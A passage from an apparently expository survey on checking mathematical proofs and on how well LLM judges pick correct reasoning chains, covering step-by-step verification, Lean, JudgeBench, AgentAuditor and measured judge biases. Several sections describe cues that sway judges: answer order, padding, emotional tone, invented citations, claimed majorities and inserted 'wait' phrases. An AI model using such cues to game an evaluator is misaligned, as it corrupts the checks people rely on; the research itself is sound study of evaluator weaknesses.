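
Finding an error in a long proof may require comparing two distant passages. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an IMO problem. An early result shows that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later step wrongly takes this to mean that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign, but a set containing 1 and −2 can satisfy the early result.

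One method has a model rewrite a proof as separate blocks, each containing premises, a conclusion and the argument linking them. The model then checks one block at a time, assuming that the results the block relies on are correct. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5.4 mini found about 90 percent of the faulty steps with or without this method, but with it the model flagged 28 percent fewer correct steps as faulty per proof.

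Research papers were much harder. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. After eight runs, GPT-5.4 mini still missed roughly 40 percent of the known errors, with or without the blocks. On 16 research-level proofs that mathematicians had refereed, GPT-5.5 found 66 percent of the errors with the blocks and 54 percent without. These proofs contained only 24 errors, so the difference is about three errors.

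Splitting an argument into smaller pieces doesn't help a verifier that lacks the knowledge to check them. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes flawed proofs in which false mathematical claims look rigorous and are unfamiliar to the model.

Ordinary code can do some of the checking. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) use a program that extracts equations while a solver is still writing and tests whether the two sides have the same numerical value. When they differ, the program prompts the solver to redo the step. This raised the accuracy of three open models by 1.4 to 5.6 points on symbolic mathematics, and each check took about 25 milliseconds. The program can catch a wrong sign, but it doesn't check whether the equations fit the problem. Every calculation in chain B would pass, because 20 percent of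 $80 is $16.

### What a machine-checked proof changes

Lean goes further by checking that every step of a proof follows from the stated assumptions by fixed rules. If a proof passes, nobody has to judge its steps, regardless of how persuasive they sound or which model wrote them. But getting a proof into Lean is difficult. Barkallah and colleagues point out that existing libraries of formal definitions don't cover much of modern research mathematics, and that translating a research result can take experts months or years, even with substantial help from AI.

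When a proof exists only in ordinary prose, a person or a model has to check it by reading. A verifier that repeats each step as it reads could easily copy a wrong sign and approve the step. The proof checker Lean would reject a step that depended on a wrong sign, unless the formal statement contained the same wrong sign.

Someone must therefore still confirm that the formal statement matches what the author meant. If a model translates the coat problem as "add 25 percent of 80 to 80, then subtract 20 percent of 80", Lean will accept a valid proof that the answer is 84. Comparing one statement with one problem takes far less work than checking hundreds of steps, and Barkallah and colleagues have a model make a similar comparison before it checks a proof. But the comparison depends on judgement, and a model that misreads the problem the same way the translator did will approve the wrong statement.

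## Can a judge model pick the correct reasoning chain?

A judge model can pick the correct chain without finding the error in the wrong one, so picking is easier than locating the faulty step.

### How to ask a judge

In the simplest format, the judge scores each chain separately and a program picks the one with the highest score. Twelve chains need twelve calls. But the judge never sees where two chains disagree, and several chains may get the same score. Qwen rated its own solutions this way, and picking by those ratings did worse than a plain vote.

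Comparing chains in pairs shows the judge their differences. *TrustJudge* (2025) includes a typical prompt that tells the judge to compare two responses, explain briefly, and finish with A, B, or C for a tie. Twelve chains form 66 pairs, which require 132 calls if the judge sees each pair in both orders. A knockout tournament needs only 11 comparisons, but one bad verdict can eliminate the only correct chain. The judge can also choose from all twelve chains in a single call, but it then has much more to read and must keep the chains distinct.

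Any of these formats can include a reference answer. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) has a judge score an answer 4 for an exact match with the reference, 2 for a partial match and 0 for no match. A second call swaps the order of the answer and the reference. A program then divides both scores by four and averages them, so scores of 4 and 2 become 0.75.

### Why human preference is a poor measure of correctness

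Early research measured judge models by how often they agreed with people. *ActuBench* (2026) cites the best-known result, from 2023, in which GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80 percent of the time on open-ended tasks. That agreement is weak evidence that GPT-4 could recognise a valid proof, because the people might not have been able to recognise one either.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue in *JudgeBench* that a judge should first ask whether a response follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and consider style only if both responses pass. People working quickly on a hard problem may put style before correctness and choose the longer or more plausible response. Some instructions to judges also mix correctness with style. For example, the instruction in *TrustJudge* lists accuracy alongside helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and level of detail.

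A judge that agrees with human preferences more often than another judge can be worse at picking the correct response. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 judges on 17 collections of response pairs. On Arena-Expert, where the labels come from human preferences, Gemma-3-27B matched the label 63.0 percent of the time and Kimi-K3 59.0 percent. On pairs from JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct, Gemma scored 66.9 percent and Kimi 93.5 percent.

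Judges also agree more often about style than about correctness. Cao and colleagues asked them to compare responses on 87 qualities. When two judges preferred different responses overall, they still agreed 92.5 percent of the time about which response was wordier, but only 67.7 percent of the time about which was more logically valid and 66.0 percent about which had the more correct final answer.

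### JudgeBench and newer results

JudgeBench was the first benchmark to focus on whether judges can tell correct responses to difficult questions from incorrect ones. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question several times, kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. Both responses in a pair come from the same model, so their style offers little clue to which is correct. The 350 pairs cover knowledge (154), reasoning (98), mathematics (56) and coding (42).

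The judge compares every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. It gets credit if it picks the correct response both times, or once with a tie the other time. GPT-4o scored 50.9 percent when it gave a verdict without an explanation, and 56.6 percent when told to write its own answer first and then analyse both responses. Given the same instruction to answer first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3 percent and OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 80.9 percent.

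A judge that guessed at random each time would pick the correct response in both orders on only a quarter of the pairs, and one that always chose the first response would score zero. GPT-4o's 50.9 percent is therefore above chance, although Tan and colleagues describe it as no better than random guessing. Requiring a correct pick in both orders also favors reward models, which score each response separately, so the order cannot affect their verdicts. This may partly explain why a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.3 percent, while Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 40.9.

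The best newer judges have nearly solved this test. Cao and colleagues set aside a quarter of their JudgeBench pairs (apparently 154, based on the percentages). On these, Kimi-K3 scored 93.5 percent, Qwen3.6-27B 90.9, the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B 81.2, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only 71.4. Their scoring was probably more lenient than Tan and colleagues'. The smallest judge, Qwen3.5-0.8B, scored 48.1 percent despite a strong bias toward one position, which would have greatly lowered its score under Tan and colleagues' rule.

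*CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports lower scores for some slightly older models. Qwen3-8B scored 61.1 percent and Qwen3-32B scored 61.5, although the larger model scored nine points higher on RewardBench, a broader test of judges. Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, scored 76.4. Always choosing the first response scores 50 percent here, so the paper doesn't use the original rule either.

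Cao and colleagues also tried replacing each judge's overall verdict with a weighted sum of its 87 separate comparisons, using weights learned from labelled examples. On the collections labelled with preferences, this raised average agreement with those labels from 63.5 to 68.5 percent. On JudgeBench, it lowered average accuracy from 73.2 to 70.9 percent, and Kimi-K3's accuracy fell from 93.5 to 80.5 percent. A fixed list of good qualities seems to be a poor substitute for working out which answer is right, since one wrong step can make an answer wrong however many of those qualities it has.

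Choosing the best of several reasoning chains requires a judge to rank them, which is harder than passing or failing each one. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best cheap judges matched human pass-or-fail decisions on 200 proofs about as well as leading models did. But Claude Opus and Gemini were better at ranking the proofs. Their scores had rank correlations of 0.715 and 0.704 with the human scores, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 for the cheap judges.

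### Must a judge be able to solve the problem?

Tan and colleagues had four models solve the JudgeBench questions themselves and compared the results with the same models' scores as judges. The table shows percentages.

| Model | Mathematics, solving | Mathematics, judging | Coding, solving | Coding, judging | All, solving | All, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 | 54.6 | 56.6 |
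| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 | 64.6 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63.3 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.7 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 | 40.3 | 47.1 |

The overall scores are close, but all four models judged mathematics better than they solved it and judged code worse than they wrote it. Tan and colleagues infer that logical errors in mathematics are easier to spot than faults in code. The comparison between judging and solving is rough, because a judge has only two responses to choose from but must choose correctly in both orders of presentation.

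Another of their experiments is stronger evidence of a link. They built 270 more pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own right and wrong answers, so every question was one that Claude sometimes got wrong. Claude's score as a judge fell from 64.3 percent on the GPT-4o pairs to 44.8 percent on these, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6 to 53.9. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) similarly reports that a model judged less accurately on requests where it had failed to improve a flawed response by itself.

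*S2J* (2025) finds that models with similar problem-solving ability are similar as judges, and that stronger solvers judge better. But it finds that models often misjudge answers even to problems they can solve. A judge may react to the text without working through the problem, so it may help to have it reason before giving a verdict.

### What do a reference answer and time to reason add?

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of help on three small Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each model judged with its reasoning mode on and off. The reference answers came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench.

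| Judge | Immediate verdict | Immediate verdict, with reference | Reasoning first, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.5 | 50.1 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 65.8 | 74.4 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.1 | 85.7 | 96.1 |

Reasoning raised each model's accuracy by about 20 points on this part, and by about 10 points on average over all four parts of RewardBench. The reference answer added nearly nine points for the two larger models and nothing for the smallest, which apparently could not use it. Reasoning took 2.5 to 4.3 times as much computing here. Showing the judge seven worked examples took about nine or ten times as much and improved accuracy by two points at most.

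These gains might not carry over to larger judges or harder questions. Tan and colleagues note that the best reward models already score up to 97 percent on RewardBench's reasoning material, probably because some of it has been used in training. However, the larger o3-mini judged better on JudgeBench when it reasoned for longer, scoring 70.6 percent at its lowest reasoning setting, then 76.6 and 80.9 percent at higher ones.

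Two other tests found little benefit. In *SLMJury* (2026), 8 of 13 small judges did better on mathematics with quick verdicts, and 8 of 13 did better on general tasks with extended reasoning. A fair coin would land heads at least 8 times in 13 tosses 29 percent of the time, so neither count is convincing. *SLMJury* suggests that extra thought adds little in mathematics because a judge can match a number or symbol. If so, its judges had an easier task than choosing between two arguments.

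In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had six judge models assess plans for using software tools, including which tools to call and in what order. Telling the judges to reason step by step improved their scores by at most 0.3 points. But several of the judges, including gpt-oss-120b, were reasoning models that probably worked through the plans without being told to.

Verma and colleagues also compared judging with and without the correct plan. Without it, all six judges, whatever their size, scored between 77 and 82 percent on the hardest requests. These scores include partial credit, so they are not the share of correct verdicts. Having the plan raised most judges' scores but lowered GPT-5.4's by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9. Verma and colleagues suspect that these two relied on the plan too heavily.

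When a question has one short answer, judge models agree with each other much more often if they are given a reference answer. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol check puzzle answers against known solutions, and any two of them gave the same verdict 95 to 97 percent of the time. But a matching answer doesn't prove that the reasoning is valid, as with chain C of the coat problem. When nobody knows the answer, any reference has to come from another solver, which may be wrong.

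### Judging the split instead of the whole chain

Giving a judge less to read can also help it. Suppose a school buys 12 boxes of 20 notebooks at $1.50 a notebook, gives away 30 notebooks, and sells the rest at $2 each. It owes the printer 10 percent of its profit. How much of the profit does it keep?

| Step | Chain D | Chain E |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 × 20 = 240 notebooks | 12 × 20 = 240 notebooks |
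| 2 | They cost 240 × $1.50 = $360 | They cost 240 × $1.50 = $360 |
| 3 | 240 − 30 = 210 are left to sell | 240 − 30 = 210 are left to sell |
| 4 | Sales bring in 210 × $2 = $420 | Sales bring in 210 × $2 = $420 |
| 5 | The profit is $420 − $360 = $60 | The printer gets 10% of $420, which is $42 |
| 6 | The printer gets 10% of $60, which is $6 | $420 − $42 = $378 remains |
| 7 | The school keeps $60 − $6 = $54 | The school keeps $378 − $360 = $18 |

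A judge that compares the whole chains reads 14 steps, of which only step 5 of chain E contains an error, since steps 6 and 7 continue correctly from it. A judge that sees just the question, the four shared steps and the two versions of step 5 only has to decide whether the printer's share comes from profit or from sales, and the question specifies that it comes from profit.

If a judge assesses each step correctly 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 49 percent chance of assessing 14 steps without an error and a 90 percent chance for two steps. This example is favorable, because two chains may also diverge by using different valid methods, with the error coming several steps later. If the mistake is in a step they share, both chains contain it.

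*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentAuditor, a system that judges chains this way.

1. A program cuts each chain into steps.
2. It merges the chains into a tree. If a chain's next step is close enough in meaning to a step already at that point in the tree, the chain joins that branch. Otherwise it starts a new one.
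3. At each fork, the judge sees the question, the shared steps just before the fork, the next few steps of each branch, and the number of chains that support each branch. It chooses a branch by the quality of the reasoning.
4. The system follows that branch to the next fork, and so on until it reaches an answer. It can also keep more than one branch open, so that one bad verdict doesn't eliminate the correct chain.

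Because Step 2 compares meanings approximately, the program could merge similar steps that a judge needs to see separately, such as "10 percent of $420" and "10 percent of $60".

The number of supporters can tempt a judge to follow the majority. Yang and colleagues therefore trained the judge on forks where one branch led to the right answer and another to a wrong one. They balanced the examples so that popularity didn't give away the right branch, and varied the order of the branches. The training reduces

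−log σ( b × [ log(p₁/q₁) − log(p₂/q₂) ] ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the judge gives to the right and wrong branches, and q₁ and q₂ are the same probabilities before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and b controls how closely the judge stays to its original behavior. The expression falls as the judge comes to favor the right branch more than it did before. "Right" here means only that the branch ends in the correct answer, so chain C's false rule would count as right.

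### What AgentAuditor gained

Yang and colleagues used small Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Three solvers normally exchanged messages for three rounds under one of four systems, including debate. They then chose an answer by vote, with an ordinary judge that read the whole chains, or with AgentAuditor. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four systems. AMC is the contest that leads to AIME.

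| Method | GSM8K | AMC | MATH | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 83.7 | 17.8 | 55.3 | 68.3 | 56.3 |
| Ordinary judge | 83.3 | 18.1 | 54.3 | 67.6 | 55.8 |
| AgentAuditor | 87.6 | 22.5 | 58.0 | 69.7 | 59.5 |

AgentAuditor scored an average of 3.2 points higher than the vote. The ordinary judge's score ranged from 1.1 points below the vote to 0.1 above it, depending on the system. AgentAuditor also used 45 percent fewer tokens than the ordinary judge because it didn't reread every chain in full.

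The gain depends on how accurate the vote already is. On GSM8K, it was 3.3 to 4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.4 to 0.7 with Qwen2.5-7B, whose votes were already 92 to 94 percent correct. Yang and colleagues didn't test large models, for which the gain could be even smaller.

This comparison is between a trained judge with a tree and an untrained judge without one. A further test on factual questions partly separates the effects of the tree and the training. On MuSiQue, the vote scored 29.8 percent, the ordinary judge 30.5, AgentAuditor without training 32.3 and AgentAuditor with training 34.2. On TriviaQA, the figures were 59.9, 58.5, 60.9 and 63.4. The tree helped even without training, and training added another 1.9 points on MuSiQue and 2.5 on TriviaQA. Yang and colleagues didn't give an ordinary judge the same training, so part of the gain from training might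 not depend on the tree.

AgentAuditor is meant for questions where the majority is wrong and a minority is right. On GSM8K, it recovered the correct answer to 65 percent of these questions, compared with 7 percent for the ordinary judge and 35 percent for a model that solved the problem from scratch. On AMC, it recovered 82 percent and the ordinary judge recovered 73 percent. The AMC percentages are consistent with a set of only 11 questions, so the difference is probably one question.

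### When should a judge overrule a vote?

Recovering minority answers is only half of the calculation, because a judge that overrules votes also discards some correct majorities. Suppose it corrects a share r of the wrong majorities that face a correct minority, and overturns a share h of the right ones. If there are m questions of the first kind and M of the second, overruling pays when

r × m > h × M, or r/h > M/m.

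The GSM8K percentages are consistent with 101 questions where only a minority was right and 147 where the majority was right. With those counts, a judge improves on majority vote only if r/h, the rate at which it corrects wrong majorities divided by the rate at which it overturns right ones, exceeds about 1.5. AgentAuditor corrected 65.35 percent of the wrong majorities and overturned 2.72 percent of the right ones, a ratio of 24, so it gained about 66 questions and lost 4. The ordinary judge corrected 6.7 percent of the wrong majorities and overturned 10.4 percent of the right ones, a ratio of 0.6. Because that ratio is below 1, the judge's disagreement with the majority was evidence that the majority was right.

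A judge can be more accurate than the vote even if most of its changes don't produce a right answer. On TriviaQA questions where the solvers disagreed, the trained AgentAuditor changed the vote's answer 25.6 percent of the time, and 39 percent of those changes produced a right answer. The accuracy figures imply that only about one in eight changes discarded a right answer, and that the remaining changes replaced one wrong answer with another. The ordinary judge changed the vote's answer 45.7 percent of the time. About 30 percent of its changes produced a right answer and about 35 percent discarded one, so it was less accurate than the vote.

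A judge should therefore overrule a vote only if it has passed this test on graded questions of the same kind. The test is harder to pass against larger majorities, because they are usually right more often. A judge that fails can still be useful for breaking ties, where there is no majority to overrule.

On the factual tests, even a better judge cannot fix most of the vote's remaining errors, because no solver had the right answer in 83 percent of those errors on MuSiQue and 76 percent on TriviaQA. All three solvers gave the same answer on 40 percent of the MuSiQue questions, so the judge had nothing to choose between. That shared answer was right only 38 percent of the time.

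## What features of a reasoning chain mislead a judge?

A judge that compares two reasoning chains can be misled by features that have no bearing on which is correct, such as their order, their length and how well they read. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of how these features affect verdicts. (The lead author, Lianmin Zheng, is not the Zheng of ProcessBench.) To test for such a bias, researchers record a judge's verdict, change one feature that shouldn't matter, and ask again. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) collected such tests in a benchmark called CALM, which two studies from late 2026 reuse.

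### Which answer comes first

Researchers measure order bias by showing a judge the same two answers in both orders and counting how often the verdict changes. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice, so the two answers were often very similar. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65.0 percent of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2 percent and Claude-v1 on 23.8 percent. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favored whichever answer came first.

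A judge can pass this test and still be wrong. Suppose three judges compare two chains for the coat problem. Chain A correctly gives $80, and chain B gives $84.

| Judge | Picks, with A first | Picks, with B first | q | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | B | B | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | A | B | 0 | 1 |

The last two columns use a method from *The Format is the Filter* (2026). A verdict scores +1 if the judge picks the first chain it sees and −1 if it picks the second. If v₁ is the score with chain A first and v₂ the score with chain A second, then

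q = (v₁ − v₂) / 2 and b = (v₁ + v₂) / 2.

Here q is the judge's preference for chain A, and b is its preference for the first position. Judge 2 picks the same wrong chain both times, while Judge 3 switches chains and is right half the time.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) calls swapping the most common remedy for order bias. The judge sees each pair of chains in both orders, and a program declares a tie if the verdicts conflict. Suppose that, across both orders, a judge picks the right chain on 60 of 100 pairs, the wrong chain on 10, and whichever chain comes first on 30. It would be right on about 75 pairs if asked once about each in a random order, and also if asked twice with the 30 conflicts settled at random. Swapping helps by showing the user which 30 pairs need another check, and 60 of the 70 consistent verdicts (86 percent) are right.

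Averaging over both orders can do more if the judge gives probabilities. If a judge gives the correct chain a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the average is 0.6, so the judge picks that chain. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff tried this in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) with eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Averaging removes order bias by construction, but it changed accuracy by only −0.2 to +3.8 points.

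Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0 to 77.5 percent by showing it three examples of good judgements. They warned that higher consistency might not mean higher accuracy.

Some verdicts change even when the order stays the same. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 116 of 438 comparisons when asked again. Lukassen and colleagues therefore subtract the changes that occur on repetition, and the table shows how many changed verdicts per 100 remain. The 2026 judges are GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B.

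| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five 2026 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two answers | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Pad the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Pad the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Give one answer an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |
| Add an invented citation to the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 |
| Add an invented citation to the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
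| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 |

None of these rows shows how often a judge is misled by a wrong answer to a question with a known solution. The padding and tone tests use mathematics and science questions, but both answers are correct and one is less clear. The other tests use ordinary requests, where the "better" response is the one a dataset labels as preferred.

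Order bias has almost disappeared from the newest judges in this test, but other 2026 studies still find plenty of it. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), judges that had to choose between two summaries picked the same position in both orders on 24 to 53 percent of pairs, depending on the judge. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares answers containing advertising, the average error rate after a swap was 31.4 percent. Neither figure subtracts the changes that would occur if the judge saw the same order twice. The pairs in these studies may also be closer in quality than the pairs in this test, and *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that a judge's inconsistency depends heavily on that closeness.

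On questions with known answers, the order of the options affected a reasoning model's accuracy much less than a non-reasoning model's. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, had models choose among ten options on MMLU-Pro questions. In chemistry, DeepSeek-V3 scored 57 percent when the correct option came first and 37 percent when it came last. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same family, scored 92 percent when it came first and 91 percent when it came last.

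Jayarao and colleagues found a similar difference within one model. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, Qwen3-4B gave the same verdict in both answer orders 76.4 percent of the time with its reasoning mode off and 96.4 percent with it on. Turning reasoning on also raised its accuracy on that part by 19 points.

Telling the judge to ignore the order, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends, is a weaker remedy. CALM's prompt includes this instruction, yet all eight typed decision models still showed order bias.

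### Length

Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list, and put the reworded version in front of the original. This made the answers longer without adding information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded answer 91.3 percent of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7 percent of the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that the judge GPT-4-Turbo tended to prefer longer arguments to shorter, more truthful ones.

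The 2026 judges have the opposite bias. They stop choosing the better answer on 10 to 19 more pairs in 100 when it is padded, while padding the worse answer hardly helps it. A correct chain that repeats itself could therefore lose to a shorter one. Lukassen and colleagues' test doesn't show whether a judge would choose a wrong answer to avoid padding.

Jayarao and colleagues came closer to testing this by padding the rejected response in pairs whose answers can be checked. On the reasoning pairs, Qwen3-4B kept its verdict 88.3 percent of the time when it judged without reasoning and 95.1 percent when it reasoned first. On a harder set of chat questions, it did so 59.5 and 71.9 percent of the time. These figures measure consistency, so a judge that stuck to a wrong verdict would also score well.

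*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests telling judges to penalise unnecessary length, or cutting all responses to a fixed length, but gives no measurements for either. The instruction could increase the bias of judges that already penalise padding, and cutting responses could remove the last steps of a proof. CALM's prompt tells judges to ignore length, but the newest judges still penalise padding.

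### Reasoning that reads well

A fluent explanation may make a wrong answer look more convincing. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested this in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* by giving judges a question and a final answer, either alone or with the solver's full reasoning chain. The judges had to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, without reasoning first.

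Tu and colleagues think reasoning chains mislead weak judges when the first step is wrong but each later step fits the one before. In one such case, the solver started from a false association, built a consistent story around it, and named the wrong person as the girl in a music video.

The table shows the false acceptance rates calculated from their results on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions. The wrong answers came from two solvers, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3.1.

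| Judge | Qwen's errors, answer only | Qwen's errors, with chain | DeepSeek's errors, answer only | DeepSeek's errors, with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 81% | 30% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

Reading Qwen's chains made the two weak judges accept far more of its wrong answers, helped DeepSeek and Claude reject them, and made little difference to GPT-4o. But DeepSeek's chains misled every judge. When GPT-4o answered "certain", the odds that DeepSeek's answer was right rose by a factor of about 5.5 if GPT-4o had seen only the answer, but by a factor of 1.1 if it had also seen the chain. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's chains look plausible and well organised even when they are wrong, although they did not measure this directly.

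The strong judges also rejected more correct answers after reading the reasoning chains. Claude rejected 44 percent of Qwen's correct answers after reading its chains, up from 9 percent. Claude's overall agreement with the answer key still rose from 75.8 to 84.0 percent, because most of Qwen's answers were wrong.

On an easy test, where most answers are correct, a judge can agree with the answer key more often while also accepting more wrong answers. Qwen3-8B solved 94 percent of the problems on GSM8K. When it acted as a judge, seeing the reasoning chains raised its agreement with the key from 75.2 to 94.6 percent, but it also accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 12.

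On 70 right and 70 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, Qwen3-8B accepted 37 of the wrong answers without the reasoning chains and 59 with them. GPT-4o accepted far fewer, but its count also rose with the chains, from 1 to 6.

To test how much fluency matters, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant facts, such as the length of Earth's orbit, into Qwen's chains on Natural Questions. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6 percent to 18.4 percent when the facts came at the beginning, but only to 39.2 percent when they came at the end. With the facts at the beginning, DeepSeek's acceptance rate fell from 24.4 to 1.0 percent, although 44.8 percent of the answers were correct. Interrupting a chain therefore makes judges accept fewer answers, but doesn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

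Tone has a large effect too. CALM's rewrites make an answer cheerful, sad, angry or fearful while keeping its conclusion. When the better answer was rewritten this way, the 2026 judges chose it 55 to 77 percentage points less often. Casu and colleagues found that when an emotional rewrite changed a verdict, the new verdict went against the rewritten answer 97 percent of the time. The rewrites may have made the answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole effect.

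### When a flawed chain has the right answer

Tu and colleagues asked their judges only whether the final answer was correct. They point out that a flawed chain can still end in a correct answer, as chain C of the coat problem does. Some of Claude's false rejections may be correct answers that it rejected because the reasoning was flawed, but we can't tell from the results how many, because nobody labelled the chains as valid or flawed.

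CALM includes a test of the opposite failure, in which a judge overlooks bad reasoning because the final answer is right. After allowing for chance, the 2026 judges failed to react to broken reasoning in 2% to 10% of cases, compared with 35% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The test is easy because the flaws are deliberately absurd, such as dividing a price by a number of unicorn horns.

### Does it help if the judge solves the problem first?

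Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 could solve some basic mathematics problems by itself but misjudged answers to them after reading wrong solutions. They showed it a pair of solutions to each of ten problems, in both orders. With an ordinary prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgements. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced this to 6.

In many of the remaining cases, GPT-4 repeated the exact mistake in the solutions it was reading. Zheng and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 solve the problem without seeing those solutions, then gave it its own answer as a reference for judging them. This reduced the failures to 3. The sample is tiny, but the result measures correctness rather than consistency. Because the judge produced the reference itself, the method needed no answer key.

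A judge that solves the problem first may use a wrong answer as its reference. Tu and colleagues didn't let their judges reason before giving a verdict, so it is unclear whether solving the problem first would have kept DeepSeek's chains from misleading them.

### Cited authorities

Wang and colleagues added statements that gave false authority to wrong options in MMLU-Pro questions. In chemistry, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 51 to 20 percent and DeepSeek-R1's from 91 to 78 percent. R1 lost 3 points in mathematics and 17 in history. On one chemistry question, Wang and colleagues saw R1 abandon a correct judgement in its reasoning because it had low confidence and the wrong answer came with a citation.

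Citations can also count against an answer. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, adding an invented citation to the better answer made the 2026 judges choose it 32 to 39 percentage points less often. Casu and colleagues found that 89 percent of the verdicts that changed after a fabricated citation was added moved away from the answer containing it. Some of the citations were implausible, so distrusting them may be sensible. A test with real citations would show whether judges also mark down answers that cite good sources.

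Wang and colleagues tried three remedies on the chemistry questions, where the false authority had lowered the five models' average accuracy from 55 to 39 percent. A prompt that warned about specific biases raised it to 53 percent, a general instruction to check for bias raised it to 55, and five worked examples raised it to 51. The small differences between the remedies mean little, because R1's chemistry score without any misleading cue was 76 percent in one of their experiments and 95 in another.

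The examples may also teach a judge to reject whatever the cue supports. In the examples the paper prints for authority and majority bias, the cue always supports a wrong option, as it does in the test, so a judge could score well this way. This habit would be harmful in practice, where experts and majorities are often right.

### What most people supposedly think

Claiming that a majority favored a response had a large effect where the answers were a matter of preference. On one such dataset, telling R1 that most people favored the worse response lowered its accuracy from 73 to 37 percent. On MMLU-Pro, a similar claim lowered the five models' average accuracy by at most 4 points in any subject, although R1 fell from 92 to 82 percent in mathematics.

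The newest judges mostly ignore a claimed majority, but converting a model into a typed decision model can bring the bias back. When given a claimed majority, Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, while two typed decision models built on it changed 26 and 27. Lukassen and colleagues can't tell which part of the conversion caused the increase.

The simplest remedy is to leave vote counts and model names out of the judge's prompt. With a warning, the judge still sees the cue and has to resist it. A program can still combine the judge's verdict with the vote afterwards. But hiding a false cue can only restore the accuracy the judge would have had without it.

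### Which biases remain in reasoning models?

Reasoning protected judges best on questions with a definite answer, probably because they could work out the answer and compare. On preference data, R1 was still susceptible to majority claims and tended to favor the later of two answers. Its accuracy on one dataset was 60 percent when the better answer came first and 85 percent when it came second.

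Wang and colleagues suspected that R1 treats later text as the conclusion of a line of thought. They inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers, and the DeepSeek models shifted further toward the second. V3, which is not a reasoning model, showed the same pattern, so the cause may lie in training data that the models share. The word "wait" helped models correct their own errors in Tsui's experiments, but here it influenced the verdict without adding evidence. Reasoning models' chains often contain such phrases, whether or not the reasoning that follows is sound.

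## Do judges favour their own reasoning and that of similar models?

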